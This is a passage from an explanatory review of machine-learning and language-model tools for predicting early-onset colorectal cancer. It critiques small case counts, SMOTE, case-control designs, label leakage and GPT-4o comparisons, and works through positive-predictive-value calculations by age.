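| Cancer | Gradient boosting | 0.76 (0.46–1.00) |
| Cancer or high-risk polyps | Logistic regression | 0.55 (0.50–0.59) |
| Cancer or high-risk polyps | Regularised discriminant analysis | 0.64 (0.59–0.69) |

Hussan and colleagues concluded that machine learning has a "superior ability" to predict neoplasia in this age group, but the numbers can't support that conclusion for cancer.

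### Four cancers

The study found 16 cancers among 3,116 participants, which is 0.5%, not the 0.05% reported in the paper. Only some of the 16 were in the test set of about 935 people. Four of the five models had a sensitivity for cancer of 0.75 and the other had 0.50, which is consistent with detecting three and two of four cancers. Five cancers would not fit these results, because every sensitivity would be a multiple of 0.2.

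The reported PPVs are also consistent with these counts. The neural network flagged three of the four people with cancer and, at a specificity of 71%, about 270 of the 931 without it. That gives a PPV of 1.1%, close to the 1% reported in the paper.

With four cancers, each one determines a quarter of the AUC. If a model ranked one of these patients last instead of first, its AUC would fall by about 0.25, which is most of the gap between the neural network and the logistic regression. The confidence intervals are therefore wide, and the neural network's runs from slightly worse than guessing to perfect. Neither the neural network (P = 0.07) nor gradient boosting (P = 0.14) had a statistically significant advantage over the reference model.

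The reference model, a logistic regression, was also a very weak baseline. Its AUC of 0.43 is worse than guessing, although the interval includes 0.5, so the model may have learned nothing useful. It probably overfit, meaning it learned patterns in the training patients that do not recur in other people. Hussan and colleagues gave it every predictor, with a separate column for each category, but only about 12 cancers to learn from. With so many columns and so few cases, weights can easily fit the training data by chance. In the test set, the model caught three of the four cancers only by flagging about 90% of patients.

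Beating such a model shows little about machine learning. A fairer comparison would have been a logistic regression that used a few well-chosen predictors, such as age and bleeding, or one that limited extreme estimates in the same way as the discriminant analysis.

### What SMOTE does

When 12 people in a training set of about 2,180 have cancer, a model can be right 99.4% of the time by predicting that nobody does. Hussan and colleagues tried to prevent this with SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, which creates artificial patients with the rarer outcome. SMOTE picks a real case, finds other cases that resemble it, chooses one of them and places a new case at a random point between the two:

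new case = case A + u × (case B − case A), where u is a random number from 0 to 1

If case A is 44 with a body mass index of 32, case B is 48 with an index of 28, and u is 0.25, the artificial patient is 45 with an index of 31. Repeating this many times produces a training set in which cancer is no longer rare, so the cancer cases have a substantial effect on the fitted model.

SMOTE can keep the rarer outcome from having too little influence on a model's training, but it adds no information about the disease. It creates each artificial patient by interpolating between two real ones. If none of the 12 real patients was a slim 37-year-old without bleeding, SMOTE is unlikely to create one, so the model will probably have no example of cancer in such a person. SMOTE also makes the disease far more common in the training data than it is in reality, so the model's scores need recalibrating before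 they can be used as risks. Hussan and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of patients with cancer and hope to collect data from more of them.

### Polyps as a stand-in for cancer

The other way to deal with having few cancers is to predict a more common outcome. Hussan and colleagues also trained models to predict either cancer or high-risk polyps, which raised the number of cases from 16 to 478. They defined high-risk polyps as adenomas or serrated polyps of at least 10 mm with severely abnormal cells or a villous (frond-like) structure, or three or more adenomas or serrated polyps of any size. Serrated polyps, which look saw-toothed under the microscope, can also become cancer.

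The larger number of cases makes this result much more reliable. The discriminant analysis had an AUC of 0.64, which is low but significantly better than the reference model's 0.55, and three of the four machine-learning methods did significantly better than the reference. At the cutoff the researchers chose, the model flagged 57% of people with cancer or a high-risk polyp and 38% of people with neither. Among those it flagged, 21% had one or the other, compared with 15% of all participants. (The paper's text gives 27%, but its table gives 21%, which matches the sensitivity and specificity.) Hussan and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of 17 risk models, mostly for people over 50, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.65, so their best model did no better than the best of those.

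They suggest combining a model with FIT to reduce the number of colonoscopies. According to the figures they cite, FIT detects 23.8% of advanced adenomas and has a specificity of 94.9%. A positive FIT therefore multiplies the odds of an advanced adenoma by nearly five, while a flag from the model multiplies the odds of cancer or a high-risk polyp by 1.5. The two outcomes are defined differently, but a positive FIT is clearly more informative than a flag from the model.

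Polyps are a reasonable target for screening but a poor substitute for cancer, since most never become cancerous. About 97% of the cases in the combined outcome were people with polyps but no cancer, so a model can score well by predicting polyps, even if it ranks the few cancers badly. Polyps and cancer may also have different predictors. Bleeding was among the leading predictors in the neural network for cancer, but in the discriminant analysis it ranked well below postcode income, the reason for the colonoscopy and body mass index. However, the neural network's list is unreliable because there were so few cancers.

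The type of polyp a model is trained to predict also matters. ACP's *Risk for CRC with young-onset adenomas may vary by stage* (2023) reports on US veterans who had a colonoscopy before age 50. Those with advanced adenomas later developed colorectal cancer at eight times the rate of those with normal results, but having an adenoma of any kind did not clearly raise the risk. Few of the veterans had developed cancer after 10 years, though. Since doctors normally remove the polyps they find, these figures do not show what would have happened if the polyps had been left alone. They suggest that many of the people flagged by a model trained to predict any polyp would have little extra risk of cancer.

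Another problem is that the model uses the reason for the colonoscopy as a predictor, which exists only once a doctor has decided to order the test. A healthy 38-year-old has no such entry, so nobody could run the model unchanged on that person. Hussan and colleagues checked for bias by comparing screening and diagnostic patients aged 46 to 49, and found that they differed only in symptoms, tobacco use and triglycerides, a type of blood fat. But both groups had had colonoscopies, so the comparison does not establish whether either group resembles the many adults who have not.

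### Scores from other colonoscopy cohorts

South Korean studies can partly avoid referral bias because many healthy adults there have a colonoscopy as part of a general health check, even in their thirties. In *Development and validation of a scoring system for advanced colorectal neoplasm*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2018) studied 59,575 people under 50 without symptoms. They found 25 cancers, or one per 2,400 people, compared with one per 195 at Ohio State. The Korean participants were about eight years younger on average, which explains part of the gap, and differences between the two countries may also contribute. But the gap also shows how much a hospital's colonoscopy patients can differ from the general population.

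These studies mostly predict advanced neoplasia, meaning cancer or an adenoma that is large, villous or has severely abnormal cells. Hussan and colleagues also counted three small adenomas, but these studies do not, which is one reason only 0.9% of Kim and colleagues' participants had the outcome.

Jung, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Age on the Risk of Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia*, published the formula of a logistic regression based on 96,235 Koreans aged 30 to 49:

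log-odds = −8.755 + 0.080 × age − 0.055 if male + 0.041 × body mass index + 0.200 if family history + 0.218 if former smoker, or 0.644 if current smoker

For a 32-year-old man with a body mass index of 22 who has never smoked and has no family history, the model gives a 0.5% chance of advanced neoplasia. At 42, the same man's chance is 1.0%, or 2.5% if he smokes and has an index of 28. The researchers set the cutoff for high risk at 1.14%, so only the last case would count as high risk.

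Age has even more influence on Kim and colleagues' score. Being 40 or older adds three points, while male sex, heavy drinking, smoking, obesity, raised blood sugar and family history add one each. The high-risk group starts at eight points, so nobody under 40 can reach it. Among the patients used to build the score, 1.8% of this group had advanced neoplasia, barely more than the 1.6% in the moderate-risk group. Among the test patients the figure was 3.4%, but that was only 18 people, or 11% of all test patients with advanced neoplasia. Offering colonoscopy only to the high-risk group would have missed the other 89%.

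*A simple scoring model for advanced colorectal neoplasm in asymptomatic subjects* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reported a higher AUC for Koreans aged 40 to 49. Its model used age, sex, blood fats and antibodies to *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. The test set contained only about 24 people with advanced neoplasia. The model's cutoff flagged 43% of people, and 4.7% of those flagged had advanced neoplasia.

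The most relevant recent US score comes from Cleveland Clinic, because it covers only people below the current screening age. The clinic's *Scoring Tool Predicts Colorectal Cancer Risk in Younger Adults* (2025) describes 9,446 patients aged 18 to 44, of whom 346 had advanced neoplasia and only eight had cancer. The score uses body mass index, smoking and family history. Predicted risk ranges from 1.8% to 22% and jumps from about 6% at eight points to 14% at nine.

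| Study | Patients | Reason for colonoscopy | AUC in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussan and colleagues | 3,116 in the US, aged 35–50 | Screening or symptoms | 0.64 |
| Cleveland Clinic | 9,446 in the US, aged 18–44 | Various, excluding high-risk reasons | 0.645 |
| Kim and colleagues | 59,575 in South Korea, under 50 | Health check | 0.660 |
| Jung and colleagues | 96,235 in South Korea, aged 30–49 | Health check | 0.673 |
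| Park, Kim and colleagues | 2,781 in South Korea, aged 40–49 | Health check | 0.72 |

All the results except Ohio State's come from logistic regression or simple points systems. The studies differ too much to rank, and the two largest share investigators and possibly patients. Still, simple scores based on a few factors did about as well as machine learning.

Newer machine-learning models for polyps have not performed much better, though they are not specific to people under 50. Ba, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Prediction of Colorectal Polyps*, compared nine methods in 5,426 people at a Chinese hospital, about half of them over 50. The best method reached an AUC of 0.675 for polyps of any kind. *Development of an Interpretable Triage Tool for Colorectal Polyp Risk Stratification*, from September 2026, also tested nine methods,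 and the best AUC was 0.672. As in Raviez and colleagues' study, the data seem to limit performance more than the algorithm does.

The highest predictions can also add little to what a doctor already knows. The Hospitalist (2025) gives the example of an overweight 32-year-old former smoker without symptoms, with a parent or sibling diagnosed with colorectal cancer before 60, whose predicted risk on the Cleveland score is 20.3%. A doctor who knew the family history would already treat this person as being at raised risk. The evidence for the score's factors is also mixed. *Clinicopathological Characteristics of Colorectal Neoplasia in Adults Younger than 50 Years*, a study from August 2026, found that neither smoking nor family history was independently associated with advanced lesions, but it included only people in whom doctors had found a lesion, so it could not test whether either factor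 makes having one more likely.

The closest equivalent for US veterans predicts cancer itself. *Risk Factors for Early Onset Sporadic Colorectal Cancer in Male Veterans* (2022) compared 600 men aged 35 to 49 who had colorectal cancer with 1,200 clinic patients and 1,200 colonoscopy patients who did not. The AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.76, but they aren't directly comparable with those from a cohort in which everyone had a colonoscopy, because the study used selected cases and controls. Thomas Imperiale's team turned the model into a tool called Colon Age, which multiplies the national cancer rate for a man's age by his relative risk and expresses the result as an age. About two-thirds of the men had a Colon Age below their real age, and 14% had a higher one. In *A qualitative study of a new metric for estimating early-onset colorectal cancer risk* (2025), Imperiale, Cheng and colleagues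 interviewed 23 patients and eight doctors about the tool. Most found it acceptable, though the doctors had questions about how long it would take and whether it agreed with guidelines.

Nobody appears to have published an external validation of the Ohio State model, although Hussan and colleagues said in 2022 that it needed testing in primary care before clinical use. Claims of "external" validation in this literature need checking, because Ba and colleagues use the word for a random 30% of patients from their own hospital. Cleveland Clinic's score has passed only an internal test, on patients from a single centre, most of them white. Steven Itzkowitz, a gastroenterologist at Mount Sinai in New York who was not involved in the Cleveland Clinic study, told GI & Hepatology News that general practice had no accepted risk score for advanced neoplasia.

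## How well do models built by comparing cases with controls predict?

The colonoscopy studies examined nearly every participant's bowel but found very few cancers. In a case-control study, researchers avoid this shortage by searching a large database for everyone who has had the disease, then adding a chosen number of people who have not.

Comparing cases with controls requires far fewer people than following a population. Sun and colleagues had 1,918 cancers in people under 45. At about 11 cases per 100,000 a year, researchers would have to follow more than 17 million young adults to see that many cancers in a year. Controls are easy to find, but each additional control per case adds less information. By a standard approximation, k controls per case provide k/(k + 1) of the statistical information that unlimited controls would, which is 50% with one control, 83% with five and 91% with ten.

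In a case-control study, the researchers set the share of cases, so any positive predictive value calculated from the sample is misleading. They also choose which people without cancer serve as controls, and that choice can make a model look much better than it is.

### What matching removes

Matching controls to cases on age, as Raviez and colleagues did, prevents a model from telling the two groups apart by age alone. Sun and colleagues accepted only controls born within two and a half years of the case. They then calculated each person's propensity score, here the estimated chance of being a case given race, ethnicity, sex and birth year, and matched each case with the five controls whose scores were closest. People with different characteristics can have similar scores, so this method makes the two groups similar overall, but not necessarily each matched pair. Women made up 69% of the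 colon cancer cases and 66% of their controls.

When researchers match cases with controls on a characteristic, a model can learn almost nothing from it. *Genetics, primary care records and lifestyle factors*, a study of 160,507 British volunteers, mostly middle-aged or older, gives an idea of how much predictive ability this can remove. Age, sex and other basic characteristics accounted for about a third of a model's ability to tell who would develop colorectal cancer within two years.

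When cases and controls are not matched, even a crude model can score well. In *Understanding Predictors of Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer in Personal Health Data*, Das, Rossi and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.80 using little more than age, sex, weight, smoking, income and a few common conditions. They used a national US survey to compare 173 people diagnosed before 50 with 63,033 people without cancer. Age was among the top predictors. The survey took place after diagnosis, so the model can identify people who have had cancer but has not been shown to predict it.

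A model trained on cases and controls matched by age will give a 22-year-old and a 43-year-old with the same record about the same score, although people aged 35 to 44 develop the disease at nearly four times the yearly rate of those aged 20 to 34. Age therefore has to be added back before a doctor can use the score. Imperiale and colleagues' Colon Age tool for male veterans does this with national cancer rates, which it combines with a relative risk based on seven factors: age, alcohol, other illnesses, family history, statins, anti-inflammatory drugs and whether the man has a medical condition linked to his military service. Age affects both the national rates and the relative risk, so the tool may count it twice unless the developers allowed for this.

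### Up to five years before diagnosis

Sun and colleagues began with 68,293 people in the OneFlorida+ network who had colorectal cancer. They removed everyone diagnosed at 45 or older, anyone with another previous cancer, and anyone with codes for both colon and rectal cancer. That left 1,358 people with colon cancer and 560 with rectal cancer. They built a separate model for each cancer because the two differ in symptoms, biology and treatment.

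They tested four algorithms with four prediction windows. In the standard version, they removed entries connected with colorectal cancer, and in the stricter version, entries connected with any cancer. The table gives the best AUC in each case:

| Prediction window | Colon cancer cases | Colon AUC, standard | Colon AUC, stricter | Rectal cancer cases | Rectal AUC, standard | Rectal AUC, stricter |
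|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,358 | 0.811 | 0.788 | 560 | 0.829 | 0.811 |
| 1 year | 1,358 | 0.748 | 0.716 | 560 | 0.771 | 0.756 |
| 3 years | 884 | 0.689 | 0.684 | 383 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| 5 years | 532 | 0.686 | 0.663 | 225 | 0.721 | 0.711 |

With no gap before diagnosis, the models also had data from the diagnostic investigation, so the results at three and five years are more relevant to screening. An AUC of 0.689 means the models' scores carry some useful information, but the scores of people with and without cancer still overlap a great deal.

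In the standard version, the AUC barely falls between three and five years, which could mean that the models had found stable risk factors visible long before diagnosis. But the number of cases shrinks as the window grows, because fewer patients have records that go back far enough. The five-year result comes from people who stayed with the same health systems for a long time, so the drop from 0.811 to 0.686 is measured on partly different patients.

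The reported confidence intervals are much too narrow to express the uncertainty. For rectal cancer at five years, the interval for the AUC is 0.713 to 0.729. Sun and colleagues obtained it by randomly splitting the data into training and test sets 100 times and measuring the AUC each time. Its width is consistent with the precision of the average over those runs, which would increase with more runs even though they all drew on the same 225 cases. By a standard formula, a test on 225 cases and 1,125 controls would give an interval of about 0.68 to 0.76, five times as wide.

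With that much uncertainty, small differences between algorithms mean little. Random forest and gradient boosting usually performed best, but with no gap between the records and diagnosis, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.809 for colon cancer, against 0.811 for the random forest. Logistic regression was the best method after the researchers removed all cancer-related entries. Combining the random forest with XGBoost made no significant difference.

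Sun and colleagues also trained XGBoost on data from before 2015 and tested it on later data. The AUC fell by only about 0.02, but the later patients came from the same network.

### Cause, symptom or work-up?

The models' leading features include possible causes of cancer, effects of cancer, and steps doctors take when they suspect it. Only the possible causes, and perhaps some very early symptoms, could help set a screening age.

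One of the strongest features was "secondary malignant neoplasm", which in diagnosis codes means a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from somewhere else. Sun and colleagues, however, discuss it alongside evidence that cancer survivors have a raised risk of a second cancer. The study excluded people with other previous cancers, so in many cases the metastasis probably came from the colorectal tumour and was coded before it, which would be label leakage. Cancers of the female genital organs also appear among the features, so the exclusion was evidently incomplete, and some of the metastases may have come from those cancers. The stricter version of the models removes all of these entries, so it is the better guide to how well they predict.

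The link with uterine cancer may be real. Sun and colleagues suggest a genetic connection, and Lynch syndrome raises the risk of both cancers. But people with a known or suspected hereditary syndrome are already outside the average-risk group. So are people with inflammatory bowel disease, because chronic inflammation can cause colorectal cancer. Sun and colleagues did not list inflammatory bowel disease among their exclusions, so part of the models' success may come from finding people whom doctors already know to be at high risk.

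CT scans are harder to interpret because the records do not include doctors' reasons for ordering them. Sun and colleagues doubt that radiation was the cause, since a harmful dose would have to build up over decades. They suggest hidden symptoms, better access to care and scans that found a tumour by accident as other explanations. Upper gastrointestinal endoscopy, in which a camera goes down the throat, cannot reach the colon. Doctors use it to investigate bleeding, anaemia and abdominal pain, so it is most likely part of the diagnostic work-up.

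Bleeding and anaemia are symptoms of colorectal cancer. Anaemia was more closely linked to colon cancer than to rectal cancer. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the position of the tumours. A tumour higher in the bowel can lose blood unnoticed for months, while a rectal tumour tends to bleed visibly. In the colon cancer comparison, 38% of cases and 21% of controls had a diagnosis in the category "other anemias". Used alone, this diagnosis would give an AUC of only 0.58.

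Being underweight is probably a symptom too, although Sun and colleagues also suggest that bowel disease can cause both malnutrition and a weakened immune system. Being overweight lowered the score for rectal cancer, but this may partly be an artefact of missing data. Body mass index was missing for 31% of the rectal cancer cases and 49% of their controls, and the researchers replaced missing values with the average. If they did so before sorting people into weight groups, everyone without a measurement went into the same group, probably "overweight", which ran from 23 to 30 in this study. That group would then contain too many controls, and being overweight would look protective. Normal weight and obesity also lowered the score, so missing data cannot fully explain the result.

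HIV, viral warts and human papillomavirus (HPV) raised the long-term score for rectal cancer. Sun and colleagues attribute this to weakened immunity, which leaves people more vulnerable to viruses that cause cancer. But their definition of rectal cancer included the codes for cancer of the anus (C21.0) and anal canal (C21.1). HPV causes most anal cancers, and they are much more common in people with HIV. Even a modest number of anal cancers among the 560 cases could produce this pattern. In that case, the model partly predicts a different disease, which would need a different screening test.

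Associations with drugs are also hard to interpret. In Sun and colleagues' study, people who took anti-inflammatory or antirheumatic drugs had a lower risk of rectal cancer. *Uncovering the Red Flags* (2025), which compared 684 patients aged 20 to 49 with 1,368 controls matched on age and sex, linked non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs to a higher risk of early-onset colorectal cancer. It used data from before diagnosis and from the diagnostic visit, so some patients may have taken the drugs for pain caused by the tumour. Its other predictors included rectal bleeding, abdominal pain, constipation and iron-deficiency anaemia. *Uncovering the Red Flags* proposes using such factors to find people who should be screened before 45, but people with bleeding or anaemia need diagnostic tests rather than screening.

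### Who is in the comparison

Sun and colleagues' study included only people with more than two years of records and at least two visits before the index date. These criteria would exclude a healthy 30-year-old who never sees a doctor, and a patient whose first contact with the network led directly to the diagnosis.

As a result, the controls were not typical young adults. Their average age in the colon cancer comparison was 37, yet half had a record of abdominal pain, 41% had received opioids, 32% had high blood pressure and 60% had been to an emergency room. This may have made the task harder, since the model had to separate people with cancer from people with many other complaints. It also means nobody knows how the model performs in the many young adults whose records are nearly empty.

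The cases are also unusual in that more than two-thirds of those with colon cancer were women, although early-onset disease is at least as common in men. Young women tend to see doctors more often than young men, so requiring two years of records may have excluded many men.

Vital signs were missing for about half the sample and were filled in with averages from all patients, including those later used for testing. This leaked a little information from the test set into the training data, but probably had only a small effect on the AUC.

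These design features may help explain why the results are so much better than those of Raviez and colleagues. With a one-year gap, Sun and colleagues' stricter models had AUCs of 0.716 and 0.756, while the London models did not exceed 0.59 in mostly older patients. Cancer may leave clearer signs in young adults' records, but the comparison cannot separate that possibility from the effects of anal cancers, known high-risk conditions and uneven missing data.

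Sun and colleagues focused on how well the models rank patients by risk. They did not report calibration, fairness or net benefit, which weighs the cancers found against the false alarms at a given cutoff. They acknowledge that these measures would show more fully how useful the models are in practice. Murthy and Schuh (2026), in *How advances in machine learning drive early detection and risk prediction*, judge such models good enough to inform an earlier work-up, "though not yet to direct it".

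### GPT-4o against conventional models

Sun and colleagues used conventional algorithms. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Truveta, a company that pools records from US health systems, also tested a large language model. Their paper, *Predicting early-onset colorectal cancer with large language models*, compared ten conventional models with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using data from 1,953 patients aged 18 to 44. They gave GPT-4o a list of each patient's conditions, laboratory results and other observations, along with some medical knowledge about the disease and instructions to reason step by step. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o by training it further on labelled examples, and this version had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 91%.

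Lau, Kim and colleagues' *ASCO 2025*, an earlier account of the work, describes the controls as people without colorectal cancer in the same age range as the cases, 18 to 44. The researchers excluded cases and controls with Lynch syndrome, Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis or a family history of colorectal cancer, so the models could not succeed by finding these known high-risk groups. This is an advantage over Sun and colleagues' study. But the account describes no matching on age or sex within the age range, so a model may have gained accuracy just by giving older people higher scores.

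The Truveta data came from the six months immediately before diagnosis, so they include the surge in visits and tests that leads up to it. The result therefore shows how well a model recognises young adults who are already close to a diagnosis. It may be relevant to an alert for overlooked symptoms, but it is of very little help in deciding whom to screen years earlier.

For the main test, the researchers trained the models on 1,853 cases and a similar number of controls, then tested them on 10 sets, each with 10 cases and 990 controls. The totals are consistent with the sets containing 100 different cases. If they did, the fine-tuned model found 73 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 64% to 81%.

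| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 73% | 91% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 55.9% |

The two models used different cutoffs, so this result doesn't show that the language model is better, although Truveta presents it as evidence that it is. XGBoost flagged far more people, so it found more cancers and raised more false alarms. A higher cutoff would have reduced both. Finding out which model ranks patients better would require comparing AUCs, or sensitivities at the same specificity, and Lau and colleagues reported neither.

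The other test, with 279 cases and 826 controls, is a fairer comparison. Both models detected 57.4% of the cases. The published figures imply about 23 false alarms for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and about 31 for XGBoost, a small advantage for GPT-4o, which costs much more to run.

XGBoost's perfect sensitivity is also a reason for caution. *Red-flag signs and symptoms for earlier diagnosis of early-onset colorectal cancer* reports that nearly a third of patients had no red flag in their insurance claims before diagnosis. If such patients' records looked like those of the controls, XGBoost would have missed more than half of them, but it identified every case. Laboratory results may have revealed signs of cancer that the claims did not, but the records of cases may also have differed from those of controls in some way unrelated to symptoms, such as the number of recent tests.

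### A language model one year before diagnosis

*TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later Truveta project with Lau and Kim among its researchers, distinguishes three tasks that are easy to confuse: recognising an imminent diagnosis weeks or months ahead, early detection one to three years ahead, and forecasting risk five or more years ahead. By that classification, the GPT-4o study belongs to the first and easiest task.

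TrajOnco tries to detect 15 kinds of cancer early. It splits a patient's record into chunks and gives them in chronological order to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which updates a summary and a dated list of possible warning signs after each one. A final step turns the summary and list into a risk score from 1 to 10. The language model is given instructions that name the cancer, but it isn't trained on cancer cases for this task.

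For each cancer, Zeng and colleagues tested the system on 500 cases and 500 controls matched on sex and 10-year age group. They hid records from the last year before the index date from the system. AUCs ranged from 0.64, for colorectal cancer, to 0.80. The patients were not limited to young adults, so the result for people under 50 could be better or worse. Still, results from the same company's data were much weaker once the researchers removed the final year and matched for age.

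A more powerful language model may not help much, since larger models such as GPT-5 did not substantially outperform GPT-4.1-mini in tests on lung cancer. XGBoost, trained on about 170,000 lung cancer cases, had an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.785 for TrajOnco. Longer records helped more. Extending the average history from six months to 5.7 years raised the AUC for lung cancer from 0.614 to 0.789, although Raviez and colleagues found a much smaller gain for colorectal cancer.

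Language models have the advantage of producing written explanations for their scores. Two reviewers checked 113 events that TrajOnco had listed as relevant to cancer and found that 90% matched the record. The errors included describing an old finding as new and stating an uncertain one too firmly. However, matching the record does not show that the events predict cancer.

Language models may be more useful for adding information that coded records lack. According to Hooman and colleagues, this includes how long symptoms lasted and in what context they occurred. Kim, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Multi-Stage Symptom Evolution Pattern of Colorectal Cancer*, used a language model to find symptoms in 10 years of secure messages from high-risk patients, then simulated a system for screening young adults' symptoms. Like VERGE, such a system could help doctors act on symptoms sooner.

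### How the choice of controls changes the result

In *Early Prediction of Colorectal Cancer Using Electronic Health Record Data*, Cui and Finkelstein (2026) reported much higher AUCs than Sun and colleagues or TrajOnco. With one control per case, matched on age, race and year of diagnosis, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.93 six months before diagnosis and 0.92 twelve months before. The study was not limited to early-onset disease.

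The top predictors were laboratory tests, consultations, telehealth visits and other outpatient procedures. The cases more likely used more health care than the controls throughout, rather than only in a surge before diagnosis, because the AUC hardly changed between six and twelve months. A surge should have made it fall noticeably, as it did over the first year in Sun and colleagues' study. The difference in use may come from how the researchers selected the two groups, and matching on age and race does not prevent it. A model can then achieve a high AUC by identifying patients who use a lot of care, but in a clinic it would flag many such patients who do not have cancer.

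A direct comparison of study designs supports this concern. In *Comparing Study Designs for Rare Cancer Risk Prediction Using Electronic Health Records*, Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026) used records from Washington University in St. Louis to predict gastrointestinal cancers before age 50. They built one model from cases and selected controls and another from a cohort. In a cohort study, researchers choose a date, score everyone using their records up to then, and see who later develops cancer. This is much closer to how a clinic would use a model, because the scoring date isn't counted back from a diagnosis. They used the same kind of logistic regression for both models and tested both on outpatients from 2023.

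They measured performance with the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of cases in the data.

| Design | AUPRC in the original data | AUPRC in 2023 outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Cohort | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Much of the fall in AUPRC from 0.61 to 0.01 occurred because cancer is far more common in a case-control sample than in a clinic. The AUPRC would have dropped sharply even if the model had ranked patients equally well in both. A fairer comparison is with the cohort model's 0.07, which comes from the same outpatients. The cohort model did several times better there, although it had looked much worse in the original data. The result covers several cancers and one health system, so the size of the difference may not apply to colorectal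 cancer alone.

### The models side by side

For comparison, the table includes Raviez and colleagues' London study and the veterans' model behind Colon Age, both from earlier sections. The veterans' model used data from six to 18 months before diagnosis, according to HealthDay's *Risk Factors Identified for Early-Onset Sporadic Colorectal Cancer* (2023). The AUCs can't be used to rank the models, because the studies differ in their patients, their controls and how close to diagnosis their data ran. Sun and colleagues' results at three and five years are the most relevant to setting a screening age. Apart from their one-year result, these are the only figures in the table from young adults with a gap of more than six months between the data and diagnosis.

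| Study | Design | Ages | Cases | Prediction window | AUC | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, colon | Matched case-control | 18–44 | 1,358; 532 at 5 years | 0, 1, 3 and 5 years | 0.811, 0.748, 0.689, 0.686 | Random splits; later data from the same network |
| Sun and colleagues, rectal | Matched case-control | 18–44 | 560; 225 at 5 years | 0, 1, 3 and 5 years | 0.829, 0.771, 0.727, 0.721 | Random splits; later data from the same network |
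| Lau and colleagues | Case-control, no matching described | 18–44 | 1,953 | None | Not reported; sensitivity 73%, specificity 91% | 10 test sets from the same database |
| *Uncovering the Red Flags* | Matched case-control | 20–49 | 684 | None | Described only as "good discrimination" | Same health system |
| Imperiale and colleagues | Case-control, men only | 35–49 | 600 | 6 months | 0.74–0.76 | Split sample |
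| Das and colleagues | Unmatched survey | Under 50 | 173 | None; survey after diagnosis | 0.80 | Same survey |
| Zeng and colleagues | Matched case-control | Not limited to under 50 | 500 | 1 year | 0.64 | No task-specific training; tested on one database |
| Cui and Finkelstein | Matched case-control | Not limited to under 50 | Not reported | 6 and 12 months | 0.93, 0.92 | Three-fold cross-validation |
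| Raviez and colleagues | Matched case-control | Mostly older adults | 1,008 in the test group | 1 year | Up to 0.59 | Held-out patients from the same region |

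## What is the real chance of cancer in a young adult whom a model flags?

Lau and colleagues tested a fine-tuned GPT-4o on adults aged 18 to 44 and found a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 91%. If a model with that accuracy were used in the general population, more than 99.8% of the people it flagged would not be diagnosed with colorectal cancer within a year. A flagged patient who heard the sensitivity and specificity might mistakenly conclude that cancer was likely.

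### Twenty cancers among 100,000 people

Take 100,000 adults, of whom 20 will be found to have colorectal cancer in the next year. This is slightly below the current US rate at ages 40 to 44. The model flags 73% of the 20, or 14.6 on average. It also flags 9% of the other 99,980:

| | Cancer within a year | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14.6 | 8,998 | 9,013 |
| Not flagged | 5.4 | 90,982 | 90,987 |
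| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The PPV is 14.6 / 9,013, or 0.16%. About one flagged person in 600 has cancer.

In a case-control sample of 100 cases and 500 controls, the same model would flag 73 cases and 45 controls, so the PPV would be 73 / 118, or 62%. The PPV is higher only because the sampling makes cancer about 800 times as common as in the earlier example. Lau and colleagues' main test sets, with 10 cases and 990 controls each, were more realistic and imply a PPV of 7.6%, but cancer was still 50 times as common as in the earlier example.

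Colonoscopy cohorts have a milder version of the same problem. Hussan and colleagues reported a PPV for cancer of at most 5%, from a model with 50% sensitivity and 96% specificity. About one in 195 of their patients had cancer. In a population with 20 cancers per 100,000 people, that model's PPV would be 0.25%.

If the model in the table detected all 20 cancers, its PPV would rise only from 0.16% to 0.22%, because the 8,998 false alarms would remain. Raising its specificity from 91% to 99%, with sensitivity unchanged, would increase the PPV to 1.4%. For a disease this rare, a developer who wants a higher PPV has to reduce false alarms, usually by raising the cutoff and missing more cancers.

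Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who do not have the disease, can make a model look better than it is when the disease is rare. Here it is 99.99%, but predicting that none of the 100,000 people will have cancer this year would be right for 99.98% of them. All five of Hussan and colleagues' models had a negative predictive value for cancer of 99%, including the logistic regression, whose AUC of 0.43 was worse than chance.

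### Age and the period covered

The PPV falls steeply at younger ages. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Patterns of Colorectal Cancer Burden in the United States (1999–2023)*, give national incidence for 2022 in five-year age bands. The last two columns apply the same sensitivity and specificity to each band:

| Age | New cancers per 100,000 a year | PPV over one year | Flagged people per cancer |
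|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 1.96 | 0.02% | 6,300 |
| 25–29 | 3.61 | 0.03% | 3,400 |
| 30–34 | 6.68 | 0.05% | 1,850 |
| 35–39 | 12.79 | 0.10% | 965 |
| 40–44 | 22.64 | 0.18% | 545 |
| 45–49 | 48.01 | 0.39% | 258 |

At ages 30 to 34, the model would flag about five of the 6.68 cancers per 100,000 people. It would still raise about 9,000 false alarms, since almost everyone is free of cancer at either age.

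A PPV also needs a stated time period. According to the National Cancer Institute, 37.6 people per 100,000 are diagnosed with colorectal cancer each year, after adjustment for age, but about 3.9% of people are diagnosed at some point in their lives, which is about 100 times the yearly figure. Using the lifetime figure in the same calculation gives a PPV of 25%, but this would be meaningless because nobody has shown that the model can detect cancers decades in advance.

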